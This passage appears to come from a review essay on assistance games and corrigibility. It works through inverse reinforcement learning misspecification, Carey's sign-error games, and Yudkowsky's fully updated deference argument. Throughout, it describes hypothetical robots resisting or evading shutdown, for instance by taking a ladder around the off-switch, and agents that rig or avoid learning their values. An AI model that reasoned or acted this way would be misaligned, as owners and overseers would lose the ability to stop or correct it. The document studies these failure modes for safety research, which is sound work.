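where q(x) is the real frequency of an outcome and p(x) is the probability the hypothesis gives it. The owner lies in on 80% of mornings. The hypothesis that she wants to do so predicts 90%, which gives a D of 0.04, using natural logarithms. The hypothesis that she wants to get up predicts 10%, which gives 1.36. The difference, 1.32, is the average amount by which the logarithm of the odds grows each morning.

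D measures only how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, so the best-fitting hypothesis can be a very bad one to act on. In this example, it is the opposite of the truth. A designer who compared the predicted 90% with the observed 80% might notice a problem. But if the robot could also learn how reliably the owner gets what she wants, even this mismatch could disappear, because "she wants to lie in and manages it 80% of the time" fits her behaviour perfectly.

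### How accurate the human model has to be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any model of how human preferences produce behaviour will be somewhat misspecified outside very narrow domains, since a complete account would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The practical question is therefore how much misspecification an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system can tolerate.

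*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses what happens when a learner is wrong about how a person's values affect her behaviour. A person with the reward function R\* behaves according to g(R\*), where g is the real link between her values and her behaviour. The learner assumes a different link, f. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R<sub>H</sub> that would produce the same behaviour if f were correct, so f(R<sub>H</sub>) = g(R\*). The error in f is tolerable if R<sub>H</sub> is always good enough. One standard for "good enough" is that R<sub>H</sub> and R\* have the same best policies (rules for what to do in each situation). A stricter standard is that they rank all policies in the same order.

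A learner that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no misspecification, even by the weaker standard. By that standard, a learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the right best policies if the person sometimes takes each available action and is most likely to take the best one in every situation, no matter how often she makes mistakes. By the stricter standard, the only error this learner tolerates is a wrong noise level. The owner who sleeps through her alarm fails the weaker condition, because what she does most often is not best by her own values.

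A wrong noise level doesn't harm the ranking of policies, but it can still affect whether a robot lets itself be switched off. Whether the robot with the magazines defers depends on how often it thinks its owner makes mistakes.

The 2022 paper also considers a learner with slightly wrong assumptions about how heavily a person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate expected the learned values to be slightly wrong too, but left the analysis for later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies alike, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. They prove that the usual models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true reward functions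 if there is an error of either kind, however small.

For the discount rate, they use a person who can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the learner assumes that she values a reward one step later at 0.90 of its full worth, while the real figure is 0.91. Compare two reward functions:

- The stop pays 1, and nothing follows.
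- The stop pays 901, and the next step costs 1,000.

At 0.90, the stop is worth 1 in both cases (901 − 900 = 1), so the learner can't tell them apart. At 0.91, it is still worth 1 in the first case but −9 in the second, so the person should avoid it in the second case. Any difference between the rates produces the same reversal if the two amounts are large enough.

A robot's errors about how the world works have the same effect. In another of their examples, a person walks across a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land her on any of three squares, the one directly to the right or the two diagonally to the right. Her reward might be 1 on all three squares, or −1 on the square directly to the right and 2 on each diagonal square. The average is 1 in both cases, so she heads right in both. A robot that thinks the floor is dry concludes that she likes landing directly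 to the right, even though she dislikes it under the second set of rewards.

These are worst cases. The guarantee fails if the learner confuses a single pair of reward functions, even if it gets nearly all the others right, and few people have values in which 901 now almost exactly cancels 1,000 later. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions in advance might avoid some of their negative results. But if the true reward function is among those ruled out, the designer has given it a prior of zero. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong human model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved. Together, the theory and the experiments suggest that improving the human model is worthwhile, but that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee that the learned values are nearly correct.

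### Why simplicity can't separate values from irrationality

Since designers can't write down a correct human model, they might let the agent learn the model and the human's values together. But different combinations of model and values can predict the same behavior. If a woman usually stays in bed after her alarm goes off, she might want to get up and usually fail, or she might want to lie in and usually succeed.

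Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an agent that can already predict the person perfectly.

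Some other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which policy is best. If two reward functions have the same optimal behaviour in one setting but different optimal behaviour in another, the agent can tell them apart by watching the person in enough settings, provided she acts optimally. Neither point helps when the agent doesn't know how irrational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that without any assumption about her irrationality, an agent can't rule out losing at least half of the most it could lose.

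The standard response to too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and they show that some very bad explanations pass this test:

- The person wants nothing, and behaves as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
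- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly irrational.

Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must contain enough information to write the behaviour out. A program that has the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three explanations, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than they are. The true explanation also has an opposite that is only a couple of minus signs longer. It reverses every reward and has the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives, so the behaviour stays the same.

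Pressing the off switch is also behaviour, so each of these explanations applies to it. If the owner's behaviour doesn't depend on what she wants, a press gives the robot no information about her wishes. If she reliably does the opposite of what she wants, a press gives the robot a reason to go ahead. In this second case, E[π′] is negative and the robot never defers.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character. The further claim that the true explanation is more complicated than the bad ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail an account of human bias would need. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But even if the true explanation is very simple,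 its opposite is about as simple.

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about reasonable behaviour that they didn't learn by observation, and that designers will have to build some of these in. Even if the robot asks its owner and she says she wants to get up at six, it has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Without such assumptions the values are undetermined, but adding them gives the robot a human model that may be wrong.

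### When the agent can influence what it learns

An agent that acts while it is still learning may be able to choose the evidence it learns from. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the danger with a problem called "Cake or Death", after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or kill three people. Each cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing people is right. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmers which is right.

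Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value baking cakes or killing people, with a utility of 1 per cake or per death. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which is right before acting. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake the cake or kill the people, depending on the answer. A badly designed agent scores both outcomes by its current, evenly split values, which gives 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, so it doesn't ask. A better-designed agent scores each outcome by the values it will have learned by then, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

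This correction isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", but its values change only when they actually say it. Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and kills three people. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would strongly want to ask, and would give up some utility to get the answer it wanted.

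Armstrong's remedy is that an agent that knows what it will come to value should value it already. His rule, "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action may change the average probability that the agent expects to give to any set of values later on. This rule still leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent is equally unsure whether it should make cakes or deaths, and can make three of whichever is easier or one of whichever is harder. It doesn't yet know which is easier, and it expects to hear that the harder option is the right one. Hearing this would leave the average probability that each is right at one half, so the rule doesn't stop the agent from avoiding it. If the agent avoids it, it will make three of the easier option, with an even chance that this is right, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it hears it, it will make one of the harder option, for a utility of 1, so it prefers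 not to find out. Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the average to stay the same given any fact, such as "cakes are easier".

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally defines two properties of learning processes. A process is unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. It is uninfluenceable if learning the reward function consists of learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. An agent whose learning process lacks these properties may refuse to learn, or may choose an action that is worse than some alternative according to every reward function it is considering.

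An assistance game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, meets the stronger condition because the human's values, θ, are fixed before the first move, so the robot can learn them but can't change them. This protection depends on the designers keeping to that definition. If they instead score the robot by what its owner says she wants at the end of the day, it can score well by pestering her about the magazines until she tells it to throw them out.

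## When the agent's reward function contains an error

Designers can follow the definition of an assistance game exactly and still make a coding error. Carey bases his objection on a very small error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. He puts this error into a series of games and checks whether the human in each game has any strategy that leaves her better off on average.

### A robot with a sign error

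The games adapt a model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). At each step, the human sees the situation and orders an action, and the robot hears the order and then does whatever it thinks best. Carey adds a shutdown button to some situations and allows for errors in the formula that turns θ, which stands for the human's values, into rewards.

His example labels situations and actions with letters, so a household version is easier to follow. Suppose a robot can either tidy the desk or clear out the attic. If the owner doesn't care about the things in the attic, θ is 0 and clearing it is worth 2 to her. If she treasures them, θ is 1 and clearing it is worth −50 to her. The correct formula for the value of clearing the attic is therefore 2 − 52θ, and the faulty one is 2 + 52θ.

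| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying the desk | 1 | 1 |
| Clearing the attic, correct formula | 2 | −50 |
| Clearing the attic, faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

The two values of θ are equally likely. Independently of θ, there is a 10% chance that the robot has the faulty formula, and the robot doesn't know that this is possible. It learns by Bayes' rule and assumes that the owner orders the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise orders one at random.

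With the correct formula, the robot behaves as the designers intended. Before it hears anything, it values clearing the attic at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 50 = −24, so it prefers to tidy the desk. If she orders it to clear the attic, it becomes more than 99% sure that θ is 0 and obeys.

Suppose a robot with the faulty formula assigns probability p to θ being 1. It expects clearing the attic to be worth 2 + 52p. This is at least 2 for every p, and the desk is worth only 1, so the robot clears the attic whatever it has learned about θ. It also learns nothing about θ from her orders. The attic is the better job under its formula for both values of θ, so it can explain an order to tidy the desk only as a slip, and a slip is equally likely for either value.

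An owner who gives honest orders gets 2 when θ is 0. When θ is 1, she gets 1 from a working robot and −50 from a faulty one. On average she gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so she would be better off with no robot. No other strategy brings the average above zero, because the 5% of cases in which the robot is faulty and θ is 1 contribute −2.5, and the other 95% can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

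### Adding a shutdown button

Suppose the owner can press a button at the top of the attic stairs to order the robot to shut down, which has a payoff of 0. In the bad 5% of cases, shutting down would spare her a loss of 50. But in Carey's second game, the robot treats a shutdown order as advice, like any other order. The faulty robot calculates a payoff of at least 2 for carrying on, against 0 for shutting down, so it carries on. The game still has a negative value whatever strategy the owner uses.

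This robot is uncertain about its owner's values. It thinks clearing the attic is equally likely to be worth 2 or 54. Both values are positive, so the robot is certain that the plan is good, and its uncertainty about how good gives it no reason to stop.

Carey then gives the robot a fixed rule that it shuts down whenever the owner orders it to, and otherwise decides as before. The owner can now order it to tidy the desk, and order it to shut down if it turns up at the attic stairs anyway. A working robot tidies the desk, which is worth 1. A faulty one ignores the first order and obeys the second, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The owner doesn't need to know beforehand which robot she has, because a working robot sent to the desk never turns up at the stairs.

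Carey needs only one strategy with a positive value, but she can do better than 0.9. If she sends the robot to the attic when she doesn't care about the things there, and uses the 0.9 strategy when she does, she gets 1.45 on average. A robot that was never faulty would be worth 1.5 to her, so the fixed rule recovers almost all the value lost to the sign error.

### Ways around the button

The fixed rule works because the robot has to pass the button. In Carey's next game, the robot has another route, such as a ladder to the attic window. The faulty robot knows that it will obey any shutdown order it hears on the stairs. It believes such an order could only be a mistake, and because a mistake could produce any of four orders, it puts the chance of this one below 1 in 400. Taking the stairs therefore loses it less than 0.07 in expected value on a plan it values at 28. The ladder avoids even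 this small loss, so the robot takes it, and the game again has a negative value whatever the owner does.

A working robot in the same game prefers the stairs, which take it past the button. If the human orders it to clear the attic, there is a small chance that the order was a slip and that she treasures what is up there. Passing the button gives her another chance to stop the robot, which could save 50, while a mistaken press would lose only 2. So the off-switch theorem's reasoning holds up well for the working robot. The robot with the faulty reward function avoids the button because of the same possibility of human error.

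The designers could try rewarding the robot for shutting down. Carey sets the reward at 100, although a shutdown is worth nothing to the owner. The faulty robot then goes to the button and shuts down, but so does the working one. Neither does any housework, so the game is worth exactly 0. A smaller reward wouldn't solve this, because it would have to be at least 28 to remove the faulty robot's reason for using the ladder, and anything above 2 gives the working robot a reason to switch itself off.

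Utility indifference gets around this by setting a separate payment for each robot, equal to what that robot would expect from carrying on once it has reached the button. What the faulty robot does then depends on the ladder:

- If using the ladder costs 0.01, the faulty robot takes the stairs and obeys the order to shut down. The owner can again get 0.9.
- If using the ladder gains 0.01, the faulty robot takes the ladder. No human strategy has a positive value.

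Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small cost, because the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. He calls this version of indifference very naive and considers another, which sets the payment equal to what the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, ladder included. The robot is then indifferent between the routes, so nothing determines which one it takes. If the designers tell it to break ties in the owner's favour, it will defer to her at every button and wherever its actions affect the chance of a shutdown. That would defeat much of the purpose of letting it make decisions, and Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

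He matches these failures to four requirements that he takes from Soares and colleagues.

| Game | What the faulty robot does | Value to the owner | Requirement violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown order is only advice | Ignores it | Negative | Shuts down when someone presses |
| Fixed rule, no ladder | Shuts down | 0.9 attainable | None |
| Fixed rule, free ladder | Avoids the button | Negative | No incentive to prevent a press; builds only obedient agents |
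| Payment of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the working robot | 0 | No incentive to press its own button |
| Indifference, ladder costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 attainable | None |
| Indifference, ladder gains 0.01 | Avoids the button | Negative | No incentive to prevent a press; builds only obedient agents |

The requirement about other agents is needed because the ladder can be interpreted in a second way. Taking the ladder could represent the robot removing the parts of itself that carry out orders to tidy the desk or shut down. A robot that would do this to itself would also build helpers without those parts.

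### When disobedience serves the human

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues consider orders of every kind, and they begin with an argument for disobedience. A robot that always obeys can do no better than its owner's orders. A robot that infers what she wants from her orders, and acts on that, does at least as well on average in every round if its model of her is correct. If she ever makes mistakes, the best possible robot learns to follow her orders only when they are right. An owner who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from such a robot, but she has to wait longer because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

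Obedience and value therefore conflict even when the robot is working correctly. This makes faults harder to spot, because when a robot refuses an order, its owner can't easily tell whether it is correcting her mistake or acting on one of its own.

In their simulations, the robot chooses among ten actions. Ten features describe each action, and the action's value is a weighted sum of them. The robot has to learn the weights. It uses maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the weights that make the orders it has heard most probable and ignores any prior. Milli and colleagues then give it various wrong models:

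- **Missing features.** If the robot can't see some of the features that matter to its owner, it obeys less than it should. She may then be better off with a robot that simply follows orders.
- **Superfluous features.** If the robot also considers features that don't matter to her, it obeys more than it would with the correct model. It still ends up as useful as it could be, because it can learn that the extra weights are zero.
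- **Wrong rationality level.** If the robot is wrong about how often she errs, its actions don't change at all. Her orders depend only on the weights divided by the noise level, so the wrong noise level multiplies every estimated weight by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions as it was.

Milli and colleagues prove the result about the rationality level rather than simulating it, and it holds only for the maximum-likelihood robot. A robot that also uses a prior needs the noise level to decide how much weight to give an order relative to its prior beliefs. That robot performs best if its model is correct, but it is more fragile than the maximum-likelihood robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should for now prefer approximations that lean towards obedience, and should give the robot too many features if they can't give it exactly the right ones.

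They also show that a robot of this type can't follow an order if no set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. In their example, three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. Whatever the weights, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one. If the middle action were shutting down, the robot would do it only in an exact tie. Carey's faulty robot is similar, because neither value of θ makes shutting down the best choice under its formula.

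### A check the robot can pass while ignoring orders

Milli and colleagues use this limitation to check for missing features. The robot obeys its owner for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that were the only order it had received. If it would have refused too many, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise, it starts using its own judgement. The robot with this check did better than the one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

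The check would probably catch Carey's sign error if the owner gave repeated orders. Suppose she treasures the things in her attic and keeps sending the faulty robot to tidy the desk. None of these orders fits its formula, so the robot fails the check and goes on obeying. If she doesn't care about the attic, the robot may pass, but then its formula does no harm.

Because the check takes orders one at a time, it can miss conflicts between them. Suppose the household robot from earlier sections only ever has to keep or throw out a pile of magazines, and can't represent the fact that its owner is writing an article. For each order, some set of weights makes it the best one, so the owner could give ten orders that make no sense together and the robot would still pass the check.

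Carey gives a counterexample that also defeats a more demanding check. (He describes Milli and colleagues' check as testing how accurately the model predicts the orders so far, which is broader than the test they use.) In each round the human chooses between a good action and a bad one, but the robot records both as the same action. When it decides to perform that action, it always does the bad one. For example, a robot might record both "shut down" and "pause for a minute" as "stop". Its owner orders it to shut down ten times, and each time it predicts "stop" and records her order as "stop". Because all its predictions were correct, it starts using its own judgement. From then on, whenever she orders it to shut down, it pauses for a minute and carries on.

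An attentive owner might notice a fault in the robot's list of actions during the trial, but the robot can't, because its check relies on the same list. A fixed shutdown rule would fail too if it used that list. This is one reason Carey wants a small, separately verified module to handle shutdown.

### Which premise of the theorem fails

Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem applies if the prior and the reward function contain no errors. His games violate the theorem's premise that the robot's beliefs are correct, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt only "for now". The attic plan is really worth either 2 or −50, but the faulty robot believes it is worth either 2 or 54. One could also say that the robot is maximising something other than the owner's utility, but the arithmetic would be the same.

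The wrong sign causes harm only because θ has so few possible values. Suppose the robot also gave some probability to θ being −1. At that value, its faulty formula would value the plan at 2 − 52 = −50, so a shutdown order would lead it to conclude that θ is −1 and stop. Its wrong θ would cancel out the error in its formula. A robot with the correct formula that was certain θ was 0 would ignore orders just as the faulty one does, because it too would give no probability to the truth. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problems as the sign error.

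Carey's second game also differs from the theorem because the robot hears the order and then decides whether to obey, whereas a robot in the off-switch game can't overrule a press once it has deferred. The game with the free ladder is a closer match. The faulty robot in that game avoids the button only because it allows for human mistakes, so Carey's result needs a robot that correctly expects people to make mistakes while being wrong about its owner's values. This hardly weakens his argument, since any realistic robot would have to allow for mistakes.

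A commenter on the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* likewise thinks that misspecification matters more than human irrationality. The commenter says things are "still mostly fine" as long as the robot knows exactly how a person is irrational and its prior covers her real values.

### Is a sign error a fair example?

Carey chose his numbers to illustrate the problem. If the chance of a sign error were below about 6% instead of 10%, an owner with no working switch would still gain on average, but a robot with the error would ignore her just as completely.

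A sign error is also an extreme kind of mistake. A robot that thought clearing the attic was worth −8 to its owner, when it was really worth −50, would be badly wrong but would still shut down when she told it to.

Sign errors do happen, though. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes one that occurred while researchers were training a language model on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model's output close to natural language. The model therefore still wrote fluent text, but it was trained to get the lowest ratings it could. The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found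 out only when training had finished.

In that case the human feedback was accurate, but with the sign reversed it guided the model to the worst possible output. A wider range of hypotheses about what people want would cancel out the error in Carey's game, but it would not have done so here, because the reversal seems to have come after the learning. The researchers suggest letting any rater stop the training, a remedy outside the learned reward that is modelled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories. The incident is evidence that sign errors occur in systems that learn from people, but not that such systems resist shutdown, since the model wasn't trying to avoid being stopped.

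Reversals in the data are much more common. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call them ubiquitous in human feedback and propose a training method that allows for them. They are a milder problem than Carey's, because a learner that allows for some reversed labels can still learn from the rest, whereas his robot applies the wrong sign to everything and doesn't allow for the possibility of error.

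This suggests that making the robot unsure of its formula as well as of θ is a better defence than calling the example unfair. Suppose the robot with the faulty formula gave a 10% probability to the correct one. Under the faulty formula, the owner would order a shutdown at the stairs only by mistake, with a probability of about 0.3%. Under the correct formula, she would almost certainly order it if she treasures her things. After the order, the robot would be about 94% sure that clearing the attic would leave her worse off by 50, and it would stop. It would stop even if it had given the correct formula a probability of only 0.5%.

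Carey replies that this deals with only one error, and the robot would still ignore the switch if it had another that its designers hadn't thought of. Half a per cent of doubt is easy to add in a game with two formulas, but only once someone has thought of the second one. To be safe from all errors, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. No computer can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values, so designers will have to rely on approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and let the robot learn whatever turned out to be important in every future situation where its values might be wrong.

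### The reply that any method fails when built wrongly

Defenders of assistance games can also reply that every method fails if someone implements it wrongly. A fixed shutdown rule can have a bug too. Carey grants that some part of the system must work for the shutdown button to work.

An unreliable shutdown switch can still be very useful if its failures are independent of the robot's other faults. In the game where the robot treats a shutdown order only as advice, the sign error makes the robot dangerous and also makes it ignore the order, so the switch fails in exactly the cases where the owner needs it. A fixed shutdown rule might fail for unrelated reasons. If it failed one time in twenty, and the robot could not bypass the button, the owner could still get an average payoff of about 1.3, compared with −1.05 from the robot that treats her orders as advice.

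The reply has some force against the repairs Carey tries. The fixed rule fails once the robot can use a ladder without losing reward, and indifference fails once using the ladder gains it 0.01. Both repairs protect the owner from a faulty reward function only if that function gives the robot no reason to avoid the button. So Carey's games don't show that a built-in shutdown rule is enough, and he doesn't say it is.

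He thinks it is quite feasible to describe a system with a dependable shutdown module within the framework of assistance games, so he does not conclude that designers should give up on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported his work, took a similar view when it announced the result in *New paper*. It wrote that even if an agent learns its utility function, people still need "additional lines of defense against unintended failures".

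## The argument that a learning agent stops deferring once it has learned enough

Carey's robots ignore the button because of a mistake in their design. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, has an argument against assistance games that doesn't depend on such a mistake. He argues that an agent defers to people because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it can learn what they know by watching them, and then it no longer has a reason to defer. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent is fully updated when it has learned everything about the goal that it thinks is worth the effort of learning.

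The blogger Scott Alexander explained the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Alexander also published Russell's objections and Yudkowsky's answers to them.

### The steps of the argument

1. People's behaviour reveals the goal. Assistance games depend on this, because otherwise a press of the switch would tell the agent nothing.
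2. The agent can therefore learn the goal by watching people. A press is one piece of evidence, but so are shopping lists, complaints and habits.
3. The agent expects to finish learning. At some point, more watching would cost more than it could add to the quality of the agent's choices.
4. It will then pursue the goal it has learned, and it expects to do this better than people would without it.
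5. It can work all this out in advance. If people switch it off today it will never finish, so it avoids shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

Without its last step, the argument would be a weak objection to assistance games. A defender could accept that an agent stops deferring when it has nothing left to learn, and rely on the agent's uncertainty until then. If the last step holds, the defender can't rely on that uncertainty even in the interim.

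The agent only has to expect that it will know more later and that the knowledge will be useful. It doesn't have to predict what it will learn, since anything it could predict it would already believe. I. J. Good's theorem about free information, which gave the robot in the off-switch game its reason to defer, here counts against shutting down. By staying on, the robot sees the press and everything that comes after it and can then choose freely, whereas shutting down would end its learning and leave it no choices.

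The argument also holds only if the agent is more capable than the people it works for. A robot that expected its owner to do the job just as well would lose nothing by leaving it to her.

### A gardener with three theories

Suppose a gardening robot thinks its owner wants a vegetable patch, a rose garden or a lawn, and considers the three equally likely. The garden she wants is worth 1 and either of the others is worth 0. The robot starts digging a vegetable patch, and she shouts and reaches for the switch. It concludes that she doesn't want vegetables. It now has these options:

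| What the robot does next | Value it expects |
| --- | --- |
| Guesses between roses and a lawn | 0.5 |
| Shuts down and leaves the garden to her | 0.6 |
| Avoids the switch, watches her until it knows which she wants, and plants that | 1 − c |

The 0.6 assumes that she knows what she wants but gardens only 60% as well as the robot. If the table had only its first two rows, the robot would shut down, as defenders of assistance games expect. More uncertainty would strengthen their case. With ten possible gardens left, a guess would be worth 0.1, so the robot would shut down even for an owner who gardened just over a tenth as well as it could. Alexander, whose example uses blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples, notes that people could want a million different things, so even a very weak link between what they would do and the agent's goal would be enough to make it shut down.

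With the third row included, shutting down is the best option only if 0.6 is more than 1 − c, so c has to be above 0.4. Here c is the loss from evading the switch, which includes the delay, the risk that the evasion fails and any harm the robot does by staying on. If c is 0.1, the robot expects 0.9 from evading and avoids the switch.

This threshold depends on how much better the robot gardens than its owner, not on the number of possible gardens. Once the robot can stay on and learn, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to allow shutdown. If she gardened 95% as well as the robot, it would evade shutdown only if the penalty for evading were below 0.05. If she gardened 10% as well, it would evade at any penalty up to 0.9. A more capable robot therefore has more to gain from evading, and its penalty for doing so is probably smaller too.

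Now suppose that she wants none of the three gardens. She would like the plot left as a meadow for the hedgehogs, which the robot's designers never thought of. The robot calculates with its own beliefs, so every number in its calculation stays the same and it still evades if c is below 0.4. It then watches her leave the grass alone, decides that she wants a lawn, and gets out the mower. With c at 0.1, the results are:

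| | Robot's estimate | Real value if she wants a lawn | Real value if she wants a meadow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuts down | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Avoids the switch and makes a lawn | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

If the robot evades, she gains 0.3 in one case and loses 0.7 in the other, and the robot can't tell which case it is in. It would be even harder to stop if it correctly predicted that she would leave the plot alone. An untouched plot is worth little under any of its three theories, so the robot would value shutting down at less than 0.6.

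Alexander gives a more extreme example, in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them shut it down, because whatever they do with the universe will at least contain plenty of that colour. The AI asks what the colour is, and they say red. It has learned the only thing it needed from them, so it goes ahead with red paperclips.

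### Making people harder to read

The designers could try to block the argument by making the robot believe that it can't learn the goal from what people do, but this would also remove its reason to defer. The robot defers because it treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they want.

Suppose the robot believes that its owner's actions in the garden are unrelated to which garden would be best for her. It would then expect her choice to be no better than random. She would pick the right garden a third of the time and do the work 60% as well as the robot, so leaving it to her is worth 0.2, while the robot's own random choice is worth 0.33. The robot also has no reason to stop digging when she reaches for the switch.

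Her behaviour might instead be uninformative because it does equally well under all three theories. She might grow some vegetables, some roses and a patch of grass, in a mixture worth 0.6 whichever she likes best. Watching her would not reveal her favourite, but leaving the garden to her would still be worth 0.6. However, the robot can copy the mixture, and because it is the better gardener, it would expect to get more than 0.6.

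Giving the robot uncertainty that no evidence could resolve would not help either, because the robot would then act as if it had a fixed goal.

The robot would also keep its reason to defer if the switch were the only thing it could learn from. The off-switch game assumes this. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption an important limitation, writing that if there are other sources of information, the robot may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide whether to act. They therefore concede that the central step in Yudkowsky's argument is possible, even though their paper is the basis for the defence of assistance games.

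*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, treats this as a separate condition for deference, in addition to well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human. It calls deference "hostage to the information architecture". To rely on the theorem, designers would have to control everything the robot could find out. A robot gardener that never saw its owner's seed catalogues or heard her complain about the roses would not be much use to her, and a capable one would have a reason to seek out that information.

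### A game with a hundred rounds

A longer game can also give the robot other sources of information. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. In this version, the human can only tell the robot to shut down, and the robot decides whether to obey. Suppose the robot proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, the robot would conclude that the action was harmful and obey. With 99 rounds left, it instead skips its turn and then asks about the second action.

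The robot's incentive to stay on can be large. Suppose the second action either gains 1 every time the robot performs it or loses 1 every time, with equal probability. If the robot stays on and asks, the human is as likely to approve as not, and if she approves, the robot can perform the action in all 99 remaining rounds. Staying on therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0.

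This robot's disobedience is fairly harmless, because it doesn't carry out the action she rejected and it asks before trying the other one. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests that such behaviour might be close enough to corrigible to prevent immediate catastrophes, although one commenter doubts that agents in assistance games come that close. The robot asks because it can learn about the second action only from its owner's answer. If it could learn about it another way, it would no longer need to ask.

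### Russell's reply that watching is also an action

In Alexander's post, Russell points out that the proposed action in the off-switch game can be anything, including "do nothing, keep observing". He sees no problem if observing is certain to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example because the robot is blocking a railway line or using up scarce resources, the robot can't be sure that people will allow it. The theorem then applies to observing as it does to any other action, so the robot should say it wants to keep observing, then wait for an answer.

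This reply makes a big difference to the robot's calculation before anyone objects. Suppose the gardening robot hasn't started digging. It can leave the switch connected and watch its owner until it knows which garden she wants. Say there is a 5% chance that she switches it off in the meantime, for reasons from which it learns nothing. Watching with the switch connected is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98, and disconnecting the switch first is worth 1 − c. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone unless c is less than 0.02. The threshold in the earlier example was 0.4, so a robot that is free to watch usually has much less reason to interfere with its switch.

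But the reply protects the owner less once she is reaching for the switch. The chance of a shutdown is then close to 100% rather than 5%, and if the robot still learns nothing from her reaching, the threshold is 0.4 again. She may well want to switch off a robot that is only watching and doing no harm, perhaps because she has read that its model learns the wrong things about its owners.

### Finishing without being certain

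Russell also objects that Yudkowsky's argument describes an agent that is certain of something false, which he thinks should never happen. In an assistance game, he writes, the agent starts with a weak prior and gradually converges. As long as it could still learn more, it will generally be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that an agent can stop exploring without being certain. It stops when it doesn't expect to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, or when it expects to lose more by gathering the evidence than it would gain. The agent can foresee that it will reach this point and will protect itself until then.

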